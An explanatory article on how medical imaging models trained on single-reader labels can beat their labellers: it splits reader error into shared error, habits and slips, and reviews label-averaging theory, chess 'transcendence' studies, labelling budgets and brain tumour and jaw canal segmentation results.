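# Why a model can outperform the readers who labelled its training images, and which of their errors it keeps

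## What are the two kinds of reader error?

Medical imaging models are programs that take in a medical image, such as an X-ray or CT scan, and return a finding, such as whether a lung shows pneumonia or how large a tumour is. To train most of them, developers collect images, have people record the finding for each one, and adjust the program until its output matches those findings. Each recorded finding is called a label, and the person who supplies it is called a reader. The reader is usually a radiologist, but sometimes a sonographer or trained technician. A single-reader label records one reader's judgement of one image.

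Some models outperform the readers whose labels they were trained on, even though those readers make mistakes. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, deliberately falsified a share of the labels on a set of children's chest X-rays, as though several fallible readers had divided the work, and trained a network on the result. They report that in most cases the network, with a training method that discourages it from fitting stray labels, scored higher than the individual simulated readers. They expect that if every reader made a similar mistake, correcting it would be "near impossible", because the network would reproduce the mistake faithfully, but they did not test this.

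A model can outperform the readers who labelled its training images, yet keep some of their errors, because reader error has two parts. One part differs from reader to reader and cancels out when many readers contribute. The other is common to the readers as a group, so averaging cannot remove it.

### How an imaging training set comes about

*Image annotation and curation in radiology* (Galbusera and Cina, 2024) describes five steps for preparing training images. Developers decide which images the task needs, collect them and remove anything that could identify a patient, annotate them, check the annotations and resolve discrepancies, and store the result in a form that a training program can read. Annotation may mean assigning one category to a whole image, marking the coordinates of landmarks, drawing a box around a suspicious region, or fully outlining a tumour. Annotation is the bottleneck,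 because hospitals hold large archives that they cannot use for this kind of training until someone labels them.

A second reader would make labelling more expensive. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, note that annotation generally relies on a single reader, that good labels require qualified practitioners, and that radiologists are in short supply worldwide. Large datasets also make a second reading difficult. Alis, Alis and colleagues (2022), in *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, trained a model to detect bleeding inside the skull on 49,968 head CT scans, which five neuroradiologists labelled slice by slice. They call a second reading of everything "impossible". Only the 5,211 scans used to check the model went to two more neuroradiologists, and a majority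 vote settled each label. They defend reading the other scans only once by saying that networks tolerate non-systematic errors in their training labels.

The Radiological Society of North America made the same choice for its 2019 competition on brain haemorrhage. According to RSNA, 60 neuroradiologists, chosen from 140 volunteers, labelled 874,035 images from 25,312 examinations, or more than 400 examinations each. Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues (2025) explain in *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* that the last 100 examinations in every batch of 500 went to two additional neuroradiologists and became the test and validation sets. The training images had one reader each.

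When each image has only one reader, sixty people may have divided the collection between them, or one person may have labelled all of it. The second arrangement is also common. Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* that in most benchmark datasets a single annotator often does the labelling.

### How readers and models get their scores

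Yes-or-no findings are usually scored by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the fraction of truly abnormal images that a reader or model calls abnormal, and specificity is the fraction of truly normal images that it calls normal. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with 100 images, 10 of them abnormal. A model that correctly classifies 5 of the abnormal images and 80 of the 90 normal ones has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.89. It is right about 85 of the 100 images but misses half of the abnormal ones, so overall accuracy is not very informative when abnormal images are rare. In a six-month hospital trial, the haemorrhage model of Alis and colleagues correctly classified 161 of 167 scans with bleeding (sensitivity 96.4%) and 273 of 285 without (specificity 95.8%).

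A model usually produces a continuous score for each image, and the image counts as positive if its score is above a chosen decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

Calculating both scores requires a reference standard, which is whatever is used to determine which images are abnormal. Ideally it is an outside reference, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient, that does not depend on people interpreting the same kind of image. Often no outside reference exists, and the usual substitutes, according to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, are the original clinical report or the majority opinion of a panel of readers. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* tested an algorithm called CheXNeXt against the majority vote of three specialist radiologists on 420 chest radiographs.

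A panel of readers can catch one member's lapse, but not an error its members share. The hospital trial by Alis and colleagues also used a vote of three radiologists as its reference standard, so a scan with a bleed that two of the three missed would have been labelled normal, and the model would have been scored as correct for missing the bleed too.

### Four parts of a measurement

Suppose that the task is to measure a tumour's volume. Any single measurement is then a sum:

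measurement = truth + shared error + reader habit + one-off slip

For a given image, the *shared error* is the average measurement across the whole population of readers the labellers come from, minus the truth. The *reader habit* is the average one reader would report over many repeat readings of that image, minus the population's average. The *one-off slip* is a single reading minus that reader's average. Habits therefore average to zero across the population, and slips average to zero across one reader's repeat readings. The equation holds for any set of measurements, however the readers behave.

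Habit and slip together make up *reader noise*. Write s for the shared error on an image and n for the noise in one reading. The squared error is s² + 2sn + n². Since n averages to zero and s is fixed for that image, the middle term disappears on average, which leaves

average squared error = (shared error)² + variance of reader noise

and the noise variance is in turn the variance of habits plus the variance of slips.

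The scheme is close to one in the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies to the drawing of tumour outlines before radiotherapy. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Level noise is one oncologist always drawing larger than another, pattern noise is a difference in how oncologists respond to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise comes from fatigue or time pressure. Level noise and the stable part of pattern noise are reader habits, while occasion noise is the one-off slip. Bias differs from shared error because it is the average of the errors, whereas a shared error may change from image to image. For example, readers as a group may draw one tumour 3 ml too large and the next 3 ml too small. Their average error is then zero, but adding readers would not correct either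 outline.

Readers often share an error because they follow the same convention. If they learn to draw a tumour's edge where the bright rim stops, but the disease extends a little further, their outlines will tend to be too small. Wahid and colleagues illustrate bias with a drawing in which three observers all leave out the same part of a tumour.

Shwartzman and colleagues measured a reader habit using 21 brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. Two raters, with four and ten years of experience in the task, had each outlined the lesions on these scans. The less experienced rater marked a smaller total volume on 15 of the 21. A network trained on this rater's outlines gave a smaller volume than one trained on the other rater's on 20 of the 21. Training reduced the effect of the slips, so the habit showed more consistently in the networks' outlines than in the raters' own. In a second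 dataset, of haemorrhages on CT, outlines drawn by hand were larger than outlines made with a semi-automatic program on 27 of 28 scans, which hints that a habit can belong to a reader's tools as much as to the reader.

One-off slips are mistakes such as a tired reader's misclick. In the haemorrhage collection, Flanders and colleagues found that the most common error was accidentally labelling a single image when the label should have covered the whole examination. In the study *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement on half of the images, radiologists' agreement with their own earlier labels ranged from 0.26 to 1, depending on the finding and the reader.

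Slips do not always average out. A slip that leaves haemorrhages unmarked can only lower the number of positive labels. If many readers make such slips, the average label shifts downwards, and that shift is part of the shared error even though each slip happened by chance. Alis and colleagues list skipping a slice with bleeding among the errors that a network tolerates. This holds only while such skips are too rare to change the typical label.

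Researchers use "bias" for both individual readers' habits and errors that readers share. Shwartzman and colleagues mean a consistent difference between two raters, while Wahid and colleagues mean an error that remains after averaging across readers. The two need separate names because averaging over more readers removes the habits but not the shared errors.

Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, found evidence of both personal habits and shared errors among radiologists. Thirteen radiologists each saw 255 simulated tumours, for half a second apiece, on backgrounds taken from real mammograms, and adjusted a test shape to match each one. The researchers randomly split each radiologist's errors into two halves and compared them tumour by tumour. The correlation was 0.37 between halves from the same radiologist and 0.22 between different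 radiologists. Slips cannot produce either correlation. Shared errors raise both figures, while personal habits raise only the first, so the 0.22 reflects shared error and the gap between the figures reflects habits. In a second experiment, seven radiologists rated how real a series of CT lesions looked, half of which were computer-generated, and the corresponding correlations were 0.56 and 0.22. These tasks are very different from diagnosis, and a correlation cannot detect a constant offset, such as a radiologist making everything larger by the same amount. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, which are usually unavailable in clinical studies.

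### The arithmetic of averaging

In an invented example using the tumour volumes, the shared error has a typical size (root mean square) of 3 ml across images, and reader noise has a standard deviation of 4 ml. One reader's typical error is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 ml.

If N readers measure each tumour independently and their readings are averaged, the noise contributes 16/N to the variance instead of 16, because the variance of an average of N independent quantities is the variance of one of them divided by N. The shared error is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it. It still contributes 9, and the typical error is √(9 + 16/N).

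| Readers averaged | Typical error against the truth | Typical distance from the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ml | 4.0 ml |
| 4 | 3.6 ml | 2.0 ml |
| 16 | 3.2 ml | 1.0 ml |
| 100 | 3.03 ml | 0.4 ml |
| no limit | 3.0 ml | 0 ml |

Averaging the labels of sixteen readers reduces the error from 5 ml to 3.2 ml. Adding another 84 readers reduces it by less than 0.2 ml, and no number of readers brings it below 3 ml. A trained model approximates such an average, even when only one reader labelled each training image, so it can be more accurate than the individual readers.

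The right-hand column shows what an investigator sees when they have no outside reference and treat the average reader as the truth. By that standard, the mean of sixteen readers looks four times as good as a single reading, and the mean of a hundred looks almost perfect. Suppose a tumour's true volume is 30 ml but the average across the whole population of readers is 27 ml. The mean of a hundred readers will be very near 27 ml, with a margin of 0.4 ml that reflects only their disagreement, and the one reader who wrote down 30 ml will appear to be 3 ml out.

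The division by N holds only if the readers' errors are independent. Wahid and colleagues point out that when doctors discuss a case before recording their own opinions, they influence one another and can spread an error through the group. Averaging sixteen opinions formed that way reduces error less than averaging sixteen independent ones.

The cancellation also depends on having different readers. The 4 ml of noise could combine habits with a standard deviation of 3.2 ml and slips with a standard deviation of 2.4 ml (10.24 + 5.76 = 16). If a single reader then measured every tumour repeatedly, only the slips would cancel, and the typical error would settle at √(9 + 10.24), or about 4.4 ml. A dataset labelled entirely by one person has this problem because it contains no other readers' habits to offset that person's own, even though that habit is noise relative to the wider profession.

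### Shared by whom

Whether an error is shared therefore depends on which population of readers is considered. The study *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection* drew on 53,045 brain CT scans from six Korean university hospitals, where each hospital's neuroradiologist labelled the scans and outlined the bleeding. If one of these hospitals had a house rule that added 6 ml to every outline, all 6 ml would be shared error in a dataset from that hospital alone, and recruiting more of its own staff as readers would not reduce it. In a pool to which the six hospitals contributed equally, the rule would move the average by 1 ml. In a national pool of several hundred hospitals, nearly all of its effect would cancel against other hospitals' habits. However, if each hospital labels only its own scans, a model that can identify the hospital from the look of an image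 may still learn the house rule for that hospital's images.

An error can be shared even if some readers don't make it. Suppose a tumour has a faint margin that holds 4 ml, and three readers in four leave it out while the fourth includes it. The shared error is that the average measurement is 3 ml too small. Relative to that average, the three have a habit of −1 ml and the fourth has a habit of +3 ml, although the fourth measured the volume exactly right. The effect can be worse with yes-or-no labels. If six readers in ten overlook a small fracture, a majority vote of a large panel will almost always record a normal bone, and the label will not show that four in ten saw the fracture. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that both single readers and majority votes may miss findings that are difficult but critical.

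## What does a model learn when each image has only one reader's label?

A model trained on single-reader labels learns to predict how the whole population of readers would label an image, even though no training image has a second reading. For a yes-or-no finding, its output approaches the reader positive rate, q(x), which is the fraction of those readers who would call image x abnormal. For a measurement, such as a tumour's volume, its output approaches the readers' average. Both results follow from the penalty that training reduces.

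### Why the output approaches q(x)

Training adjusts a model until a penalty, called the loss, is as small as possible over all the training images. For yes-or-no findings, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The model outputs a number p between 0 and 1. If the reader called the image abnormal, the loss is −log p, and if the reader called it normal, the loss is −log(1 − p). An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 when the label is "abnormal" and 4.6 when it is "normal".

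Suppose that chance alone decides which reader gets image x. The label is then "abnormal" with probability q(x), and the expected loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q. If 70% of readers would call an image abnormal, an output of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The best output is the chance that a randomly chosen reader would call the image abnormal, which may differ from the chance that the patient is ill.

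Models that predict measurements are usually trained with a different loss, the squared error (y − m)², where y is the reader's measurement and m is the model's. Averaged over readers, this loss equals the variance of their readings plus the squared distance between m and the readers' average. The model can't change the variance, so its best output is the readers' average. For the 30 ml tumour that readers measure as 27 ml on average, the best output is 27 ml, which removes the reader noise but keeps the 3 ml of shared error.

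Neither derivation needs a second label on any image. The total loss has one term per label, and two labels contribute the same amount on average whether they belong to one image or to two images with the same q. In *Transcendence*, a study of models that outperform the people they imitate, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also assume that a randomly chosen expert labels each example. They note that this is equivalent to having every expert label every example, because they allow the model unlimited data.

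### From q(x) to a majority vote

With a decision threshold of one half, the model calls an image abnormal when more than half of the reader population would, which is the same result as a majority vote of the whole population.

The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 why a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose that each reader is right about an image with probability 0.7, independently of the others. In a panel of three, all the readers are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five readers and 92.2% with eleven, and approaches 100% as the panel grows. A model that learned q(x) exactly would be right about every such image, even though 30% of its training labels were wrong.

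In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) apply the same formula to paid labellers and point out that a panel is less accurate than its members when each is right less than half of the time. At 40%, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time and a panel of five 31.7%. Their formula for panels with unequal members shows that three readers who are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time reach 78.5% together, which beats the best of them. At 55%, 70% and 85%, the panel reaches only 79.3%, which is worse than the best reader alone. This disadvantage shrinks as the panel grows, provided that the members' errors stay independent and their average accuracy stays above one half.

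Condorcet's result requires readers to be right more often than wrong on each image, not just on average. Suppose readers are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the images and 30% of the time on the remaining third. Their overall accuracy is still 70%. An unlimited panel would be right about every image in the larger group and wrong about every image in the smaller one, so its accuracy would be 67%, slightly lower than a single reader's.

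### Where the averaging happens

No two patients' X-rays are identical, so the model has to average labels across similar images that different people read. A neural network, the usual kind of imaging model, converts each image into a list of numerical features and computes its output from them. Images with similar features get similar outputs.

Suppose that 200 training images show much the same faint shadow, that many readers divided them up at random, and that 120 of the labels are "abnormal". These 120 images look no different from the other 80, and their labels differ only because of who happened to read them. The network therefore minimizes its loss by outputting about 0.6 for all 200. If 0.6 is also the true value of q for these images, the sampling error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035, so the output is very likely to fall on the same side of one half as the population's vote.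 With only ten such images, the sampling error would be about 0.15, and most of the ten labels would be "normal" in roughly one dataset out of six.

Chess is a clear example of averaging across similar inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on records of human games, and they report that after about the sixteenth move most positions occur only once in their data. The network therefore has only one player's move to learn from in each of those positions. Two of their three networks still played better than the players in their data (results below), so these two must have combined moves from related positions. When the researchers mapped one network's internal features, similar openings were close together.

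The averaging also fails if the network memorises its training labels. Because each training image has one label, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs 1 for every image labelled "abnormal" and 0 for every other image, even where the label is wrong. A large enough network can come close to this, and it then learns the readers' slips too. Developers can guard against memorising by stopping the training once the loss on a separate set of images begins to rise. These images can have single-reader labels too, since the expected loss on them is also lowest at q(x). Hibi and colleagues trained a network on falsified X-ray labels using a method designed to prevent memorising, and the network did well.

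### When the assignment of images depends on their content

The derivation of q(x) assumed that chance decides who reads each image. Without that assumption, the best output is a weighted average:

target(x) = Σ g(r | x) · f_r(x)

Here f_r(x) is the chance that reader r would call image x abnormal, and g(r | x) is the chance that an image like x went to reader r. If g is the same for every reader, the target is q(x). If some visible feature of the image indicates that reader r read it, g(r | x) rises and the target moves towards f_r(x).

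Suppose that two readers label all the images. For a certain kind of borderline nodule, reader A says "abnormal" 80% of the time and reader B 40% of the time. If the images are split equally between them at random, A's leniency and B's strictness offset each other, and the target is 0.6 for every such nodule. Now suppose that A reads everything from one scanner and B everything from another. Scanners differ in the grain and contrast of their images, and a network can easily pick up these differences. The target becomes 0.8 for nodules from A's scanner and 0.4 for nodules from B's. At a threshold of 0.5, the model calls this kind of nodule abnormal on A's scanner and normal on B's.

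An ordinary test can lead developers to choose the model with this fault. If the test images come from the same two scanners and carry labels from the same two readers, the model that has learned the readers' habits agrees with 80% of A's labels and 60% of B's, or 70% overall. A model that had learned the average of 0.6 would call every such nodule abnormal and agree with only 60% of the labels.

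Visible features other than the scanner can have the same effect if they go with a particular reader, for example if one radiologist reads all the children's X-rays, or if each hospital labels its own scans, as in the Korean haemorrhage dataset. Randomly assigning the images to readers removes the problem and takes little effort.

If developers record who supplied each label, they can also try to estimate the habits and subtract them. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) give each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each possible label to images of each true category. One part of their model estimates the true category from the image, and the confusion matrix converts that estimate into a prediction of that annotator's label. Many combinations of categories and matrices fit the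 labels equally well, so the method adds a penalty that selects the one in which the annotators are as unreliable as the data permit. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the fit is exact and if, on average across annotators, the correct label is sufficiently dominant in each category. In experiments that included simulated annotators and real labels on heart ultrasound images, the method was able to estimate annotators' skill with only one label per image.

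The proof assumes that a reader's errors depend only on the image's true category. That assumption is hard to rely on when a reader works with only one scanner, because the look of that scanner's images can explain the reader's labels equally well. Errors shared by most readers are a greater difficulty. If most readers overlook faint fractures, the method can't detect the mistake, because most labels on those images are wrong.

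### Can the model beat the best reader?

The average reader is a low standard for a model to exceed, and a hospital would like to know whether the model can outperform the best reader who labelled its training images. Zhang and colleagues prove several results about this. They use the term "transcendence" for cases where a model's average score exceeds that of every expert who contributed to its training data.

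Their Proposition 1 states that a model cannot outperform the best expert by imitation alone. Suppose the model learns the experts' mixture exactly and answers by sampling from it, so that it outputs "abnormal" 70% of the time when the mixture gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.7. It then behaves like an expert picked at random for each question. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. With three readers who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the sampling model is right 70% of the time.

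The improvement comes from choosing the most likely answer. Language models and similar systems have a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 they sample from the probabilities they have learned, and as the temperature approaches zero they give the most likely answer every time. By Proposition 2, a model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the most likely answer beats that expert. For a yes-or-no finding, a threshold of one half has the same effect, so a typical diagnostic model already chooses the most likely answer. A model that outputs measurements doesn't need this step, because the readers' average is already more accurate than a typical single reading.

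Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases in which the most likely answer is the right one. Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who usually gives the correct answer but sometimes answers at random. With two possible answers, an expert who answers at random 40% of the time is right 80% of the time, because half of the random answers are correct. The correct answer is still the most common one for every input, so a model that gives the most likely answer is always right. One reader's labels are therefore enough to train a model that outperforms the reader, as long as the reader's errors are random. If the reader usually mislabels a certain kind of image, the most common label for that kind is wrong, and the model repeats the error.

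In Proposition 4, several experts each know one part of the subject perfectly and guess everywhere else. If there are ten such readers and the question is yes-or-no, one reader knows the answer for any given image and the other nine are right half of the time. A reader chosen at random therefore gives the correct answer with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the ten parts are equally common, each reader labels 55% of images correctly, while a model that always chooses the more likely answer labels all of them correctly.

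That result depends heavily on how the other nine readers err. If they lean slightly towards the same wrong answer and are right only 40% of the time, the probability that a label is correct falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The model is then wrong about every image, including those the tenth reader labelled correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess games played by people. They took about a billion games from Lichess and trained separate networks on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received only the text of the moves, with no board or rules. The researchers rated the networks by having them play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage of the paper puts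 the 1000 network nearer 1450. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different places.

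Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 network to less diverse data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in each successively stronger dataset. This fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because moves also become less varied when players make fewer mistakes, which leaves less noise to remove. The measurement also does not show which of the remaining mistakes the players share.

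A smaller test by the same researchers is closer to single-reader labelling. They created five artificial experts, each of which sorted inputs into ten categories using a slightly distorted version of the correct rule. For each of 10,000 examples, one expert chosen at random supplied the label. Each expert was consistent, so all its errors were habits rather than slips. The trained model still beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The habits of five labellers can therefore cancel out enough to be useful, at least when those habits have nothing in common.

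### Other ways past the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the chess study, distinguishes cancelling errors, which it calls skill denoising, from two other ways a model can outperform its sources: skill selection and skill generalization. In skill selection, the data contain more answers from people who know the subject. In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from different experts to answer questions that none of them could.

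To study these separately, they built a collection of facts about fictional people and places and had artificial experts write paragraphs about them. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew some of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, the language model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to 20%, as expected from Proposition 1.

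This result does not carry over to yes-or-no findings. A question about a fictional person's birthplace has many possible wrong answers, so 80 mistaken experts split their votes among them while the 20 who know the answer agree. A scan for haemorrhage has only one possible wrong answer. If 80% of readers are wrong, they all give the same wrong label, and the model learns it.

Skill selection complicates the advice to assign images at random. In the formula for the target, g(r | x) may be larger for readers who are good at images like x. Suppose one radiologist is right about 90% of chest scans and 60% of head scans, and another is right about 60% of chest scans and 90% of head scans. If the two kinds of scan are equally common and assignment is random, 75% of labels are right, which is also each radiologist's overall accuracy. If nine scans in ten go to the radiologist who is better at them,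 87% of labels are right. A model could then be more accurate than either radiologist even by sampling. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires a positive association between how much more likely one expert is than the other to supply an example and how much better that expert is at it.

Selection can also overcome errors that non-specialists share, provided that the non-specialists stay away from the subject. Abreu and colleagues introduce selection for this reason, observing that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it. In a second experiment, they varied how strictly the artificial experts kept to their own areas. With enough experts who kept strictly to their areas, the model was highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. It therefore helps to assign paediatric scans to paediatric radiologists, but not to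 assign scans by who works nearest the scanner.

### More images, or more labels per image?

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on new images or on more readings of images already in the collection. The better choice depends on how much an image costs compared with a label, how accurate the readers are, and how the developer uses repeated labels.

The more an image costs relative to a label, the fewer images a developer gives up by buying extra labels. If images are free and a label costs one unit, 1,000 units pay for 1,000 images with one label each or 333 images with three. If obtaining and preparing an image costs nine units, the same budget pays for 100 images with one label each or 83 with three, a reduction of only a sixth.

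Sheng and colleagues examined this choice in 2008, before neural networks dominated image analysis. They trained decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, on twelve datasets of about 1,000 to 8,600 examples each, with artificially generated label errors. Repeated labels sometimes helped even when new examples were free, mainly when the labels were very noisy. When examples cost money, labelling all of them several times could give a considerable advantage. Adding labels only to selected examples whose correct label was uncertain generally worked better still. Sheng and colleagues reason that another label is less useful for an example with a dozen identical labels than for one with two conflicting labels.

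Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a result more favourable to single labels. Their method begins by training a network on the raw labels. It compares each worker's labels with the network's predictions to estimate how reliable that worker is, gives reliable workers' labels more weight, and trains again. They assume that unlabelled images cost nothing and that workers receive images at random. For a yes-or-no task with equally accurate workers, they derive an upper limit on the model's excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model of its type. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is proportional to √r / (1 − 2β), where r is the number of labels per image and β measures how much doubt remains about an image's true category after r labels. Working the formula out for large datasets gives these values:

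| Accuracy of each worker | One label per image | Three labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

A lower limit is better. Collecting three labels per image leaves a third as many images, which multiplies the limit by √3, so the extra labels help only if they remove enough doubt to outweigh that increase. Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per image is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Labellers' real accuracy could plausibly be above or below that figure. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), for example, simulates accuracies of 80% to 100% for one situation and 60% to 90% for a harder one.

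In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, single labels remained the best choice far below the threshold. One test used small photographs in ten categories and simulated workers. Only one worker in five was reliable and the rest guessed, so about 28% of labels were correct. For a fixed total number of labels, their method still did best with one per image. An older method that judged workers only by their agreement with one another improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because it needs repeated labels to tell good workers from bad ones. In a test with real annotations of everyday scenes, labelling as many images as possible once each again gave the best result.

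When several readers have labelled each image, the common practice is to reduce their labels to a majority vote and train on the result. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares this with training on every label separately. Its mathematical model has n images with m labels each, and a single linear boundary separates the images that most readers call abnormal from the rest. If training uses every label and the trained model describes the readers correctly, the variance of the estimated boundary is proportional to 1/(nm). Only the total number of labels matters, so 9,000 labels give the same variance on 9,000 images as on 1,000 images with nine each. If training uses only the majority vote for each image, the variance falls only as 1/(n√m), which with nine labels per image is on the order of three times as large.

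The loss occurs because a vote of nine to nothing and a vote of five to four produce the same label. Voting also changes the target. For an image with q = 0.7, a model trained on individual labels learns 0.7, while a model trained on the votes of five readers learns 0.837, the chance that most of the five would call the image abnormal. The outputs become more extreme as the panels grow, and they no longer estimate the fraction of readers who would call the image abnormal.

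Majority votes have one advantage in this theory. If the model rests on a wrong assumption about the readers, such as that all are equally careful, the variance with separate labels stops falling as m grows, while with votes it continues to fall slowly. Cheng and colleagues tested both approaches on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, and on 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. Separate labels gave lower error and more accurate probabilities on the birds. In the larger set, readers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two approaches hardly differed. On the 441 images where agreement was at most 90%, separate labels again did better.

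For most hospital projects, these results favour one label on each of many images, with the images divided at random among different readers. Archives are full of unlabelled scans, and for many findings radiologists are right more than 82.5% of the time. New images also show anatomy and disease that the earlier ones did not, a benefit that the linear model of Cheng and colleagues leaves out. The studies all treat labellers' errors as independent once the image or its true category is fixed, and none allows for images on which most labellers agree on the wrong answer. More labels on such images, or more images like them, only bring the model closer to that wrong answer. The case for repeated readings is stronger for rare diseases, because a hospital with only 80 cases has no others to label.

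## Have models trained this way outperformed their labellers?

Several models have outperformed their labellers at outlining brain tumours, tracing a canal in the jaw and estimating the maturity of children's bones. In each case, people who read the same kind of image also decided what counted as correct, which limits what these results can show.

### A blinded comparison of tumour outlines

Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*, compared a network's outlines with those of the technicians who had supplied its training labels. They used 741 MRI exams from 729 untreated patients, 641 for training and 100 for testing. Each exam included a scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, which makes parts of the tumour light up (radiologists call this enhancement), and a FLAIR scan, which weakens the signal from fluid and shows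 abnormal tissue as bright. Technicians had outlined the tumour on both scans, and the researchers combined the two regions into one.

Twenty neuroradiologists, with 14 years of experience on average, compared the technicians' and the network's outlines side by side, without knowing which was which. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with the visible tumour) to 10 (a perfect match). Four neuroradiologists judged each test exam, for a total of 400 comparisons. The network's mean score was 7.31 and the technicians' was 6.97. The difference of 0.34 is modest, since 6 meant a good match and 8 a very good one, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00007).

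The Dice coefficient, the usual measure for scoring outlines, could not have shown this win. It runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference to 1 for perfect overlap. The network's mean score against the technicians' outlines was 0.87. Those outlines would score 1 against themselves, so no network can beat its labellers on this measure, and every mistake of theirs it corrects lowers its score.

Some of the technicians' mistakes look like noise. In the exam with the lowest Dice coefficient, the technician had marked bright areas beside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Such areas usually come from disease of the small blood vessels, and the network left them out. In the exam where the judges most favoured the network, the technician had omitted the enhancing core of the tumour. The network also made serious mistakes, leaving out large enhancing regions in the exam where the judges most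 favoured the technician. In another exam with low agreement, both the technician and the network missed enhancing tumour. This could be a shared error, but a single exam cannot show whether other technicians would have missed the same regions.

Some of the training labels combined outlines by more than one technician. The collection held 2,337 outlines of 1,482 scans, about 1.6 per scan. When two technicians had outlined the same scan, Mitchell and colleagues kept only the region both had marked. When more than two had, they took a majority vote for each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. A supervisor who had long experience of the task but was not a qualified neuroradiologist had also reviewed every outline. The review and merging probably removed some slips before training began.

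Keeping only the region that two technicians agree on can also add an error. If a fraction q of technicians would mark a voxel at the tumour's edge, two of them working independently will both mark it with probability q². A network trained only on such overlaps would include the voxel when q² exceeds one half, or q exceeds about 0.71, so its outlines would be smaller than the typical technician's. The test exams came from the same collection, so the judges probably compared the network with merged outlines in some cases too.

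The winning model was also an ensemble of five networks, each trained on the same 641 exams but from different random starting settings. Combining networks reduces the variation that comes from training. One technician working alone doesn't have that advantage, so part of the 0.34 may come from the ensemble. Combining networks could not have removed an error that the outlines shared.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the model's better performance to noise in the labels. They write that models generally exceed the average accuracy of their labels if the labels are more than 50% accurate, but the Condorcet example showed that an average above 50% is not enough.

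### Scores against a panel of readers

Järnstedt, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of deep learning segmentation and multigrader-annotated mandibular canals*, had a panel of radiologists score a network that traces the mandibular canal, which carries a nerve and blood vessels through the lower jaw. Dentists placing implants should stay at least 2 mm above the canal.

Two radiologists labelled the 982 scans used to develop the network, one labelling 90% and the other 10%. They and two other radiologists then each traced the canals on 150 test scans, and a vote among the four became the reference. The network's median distance from this reference was 0.39 mm, compared with 0.47 mm for the main labeller, 0.42 mm for the second labeller, and 0.55 and 0.62 mm for the other two radiologists.

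The network therefore beat both of its labellers, even though their votes, but not its tracings, had helped to form the reference. The voting rule may have helped the network indirectly. A tie counted as canal, so two votes out of four were enough to include a voxel. If the two labellers shared a habit, they could put it into the reference by themselves, and the network could have learned it from them.

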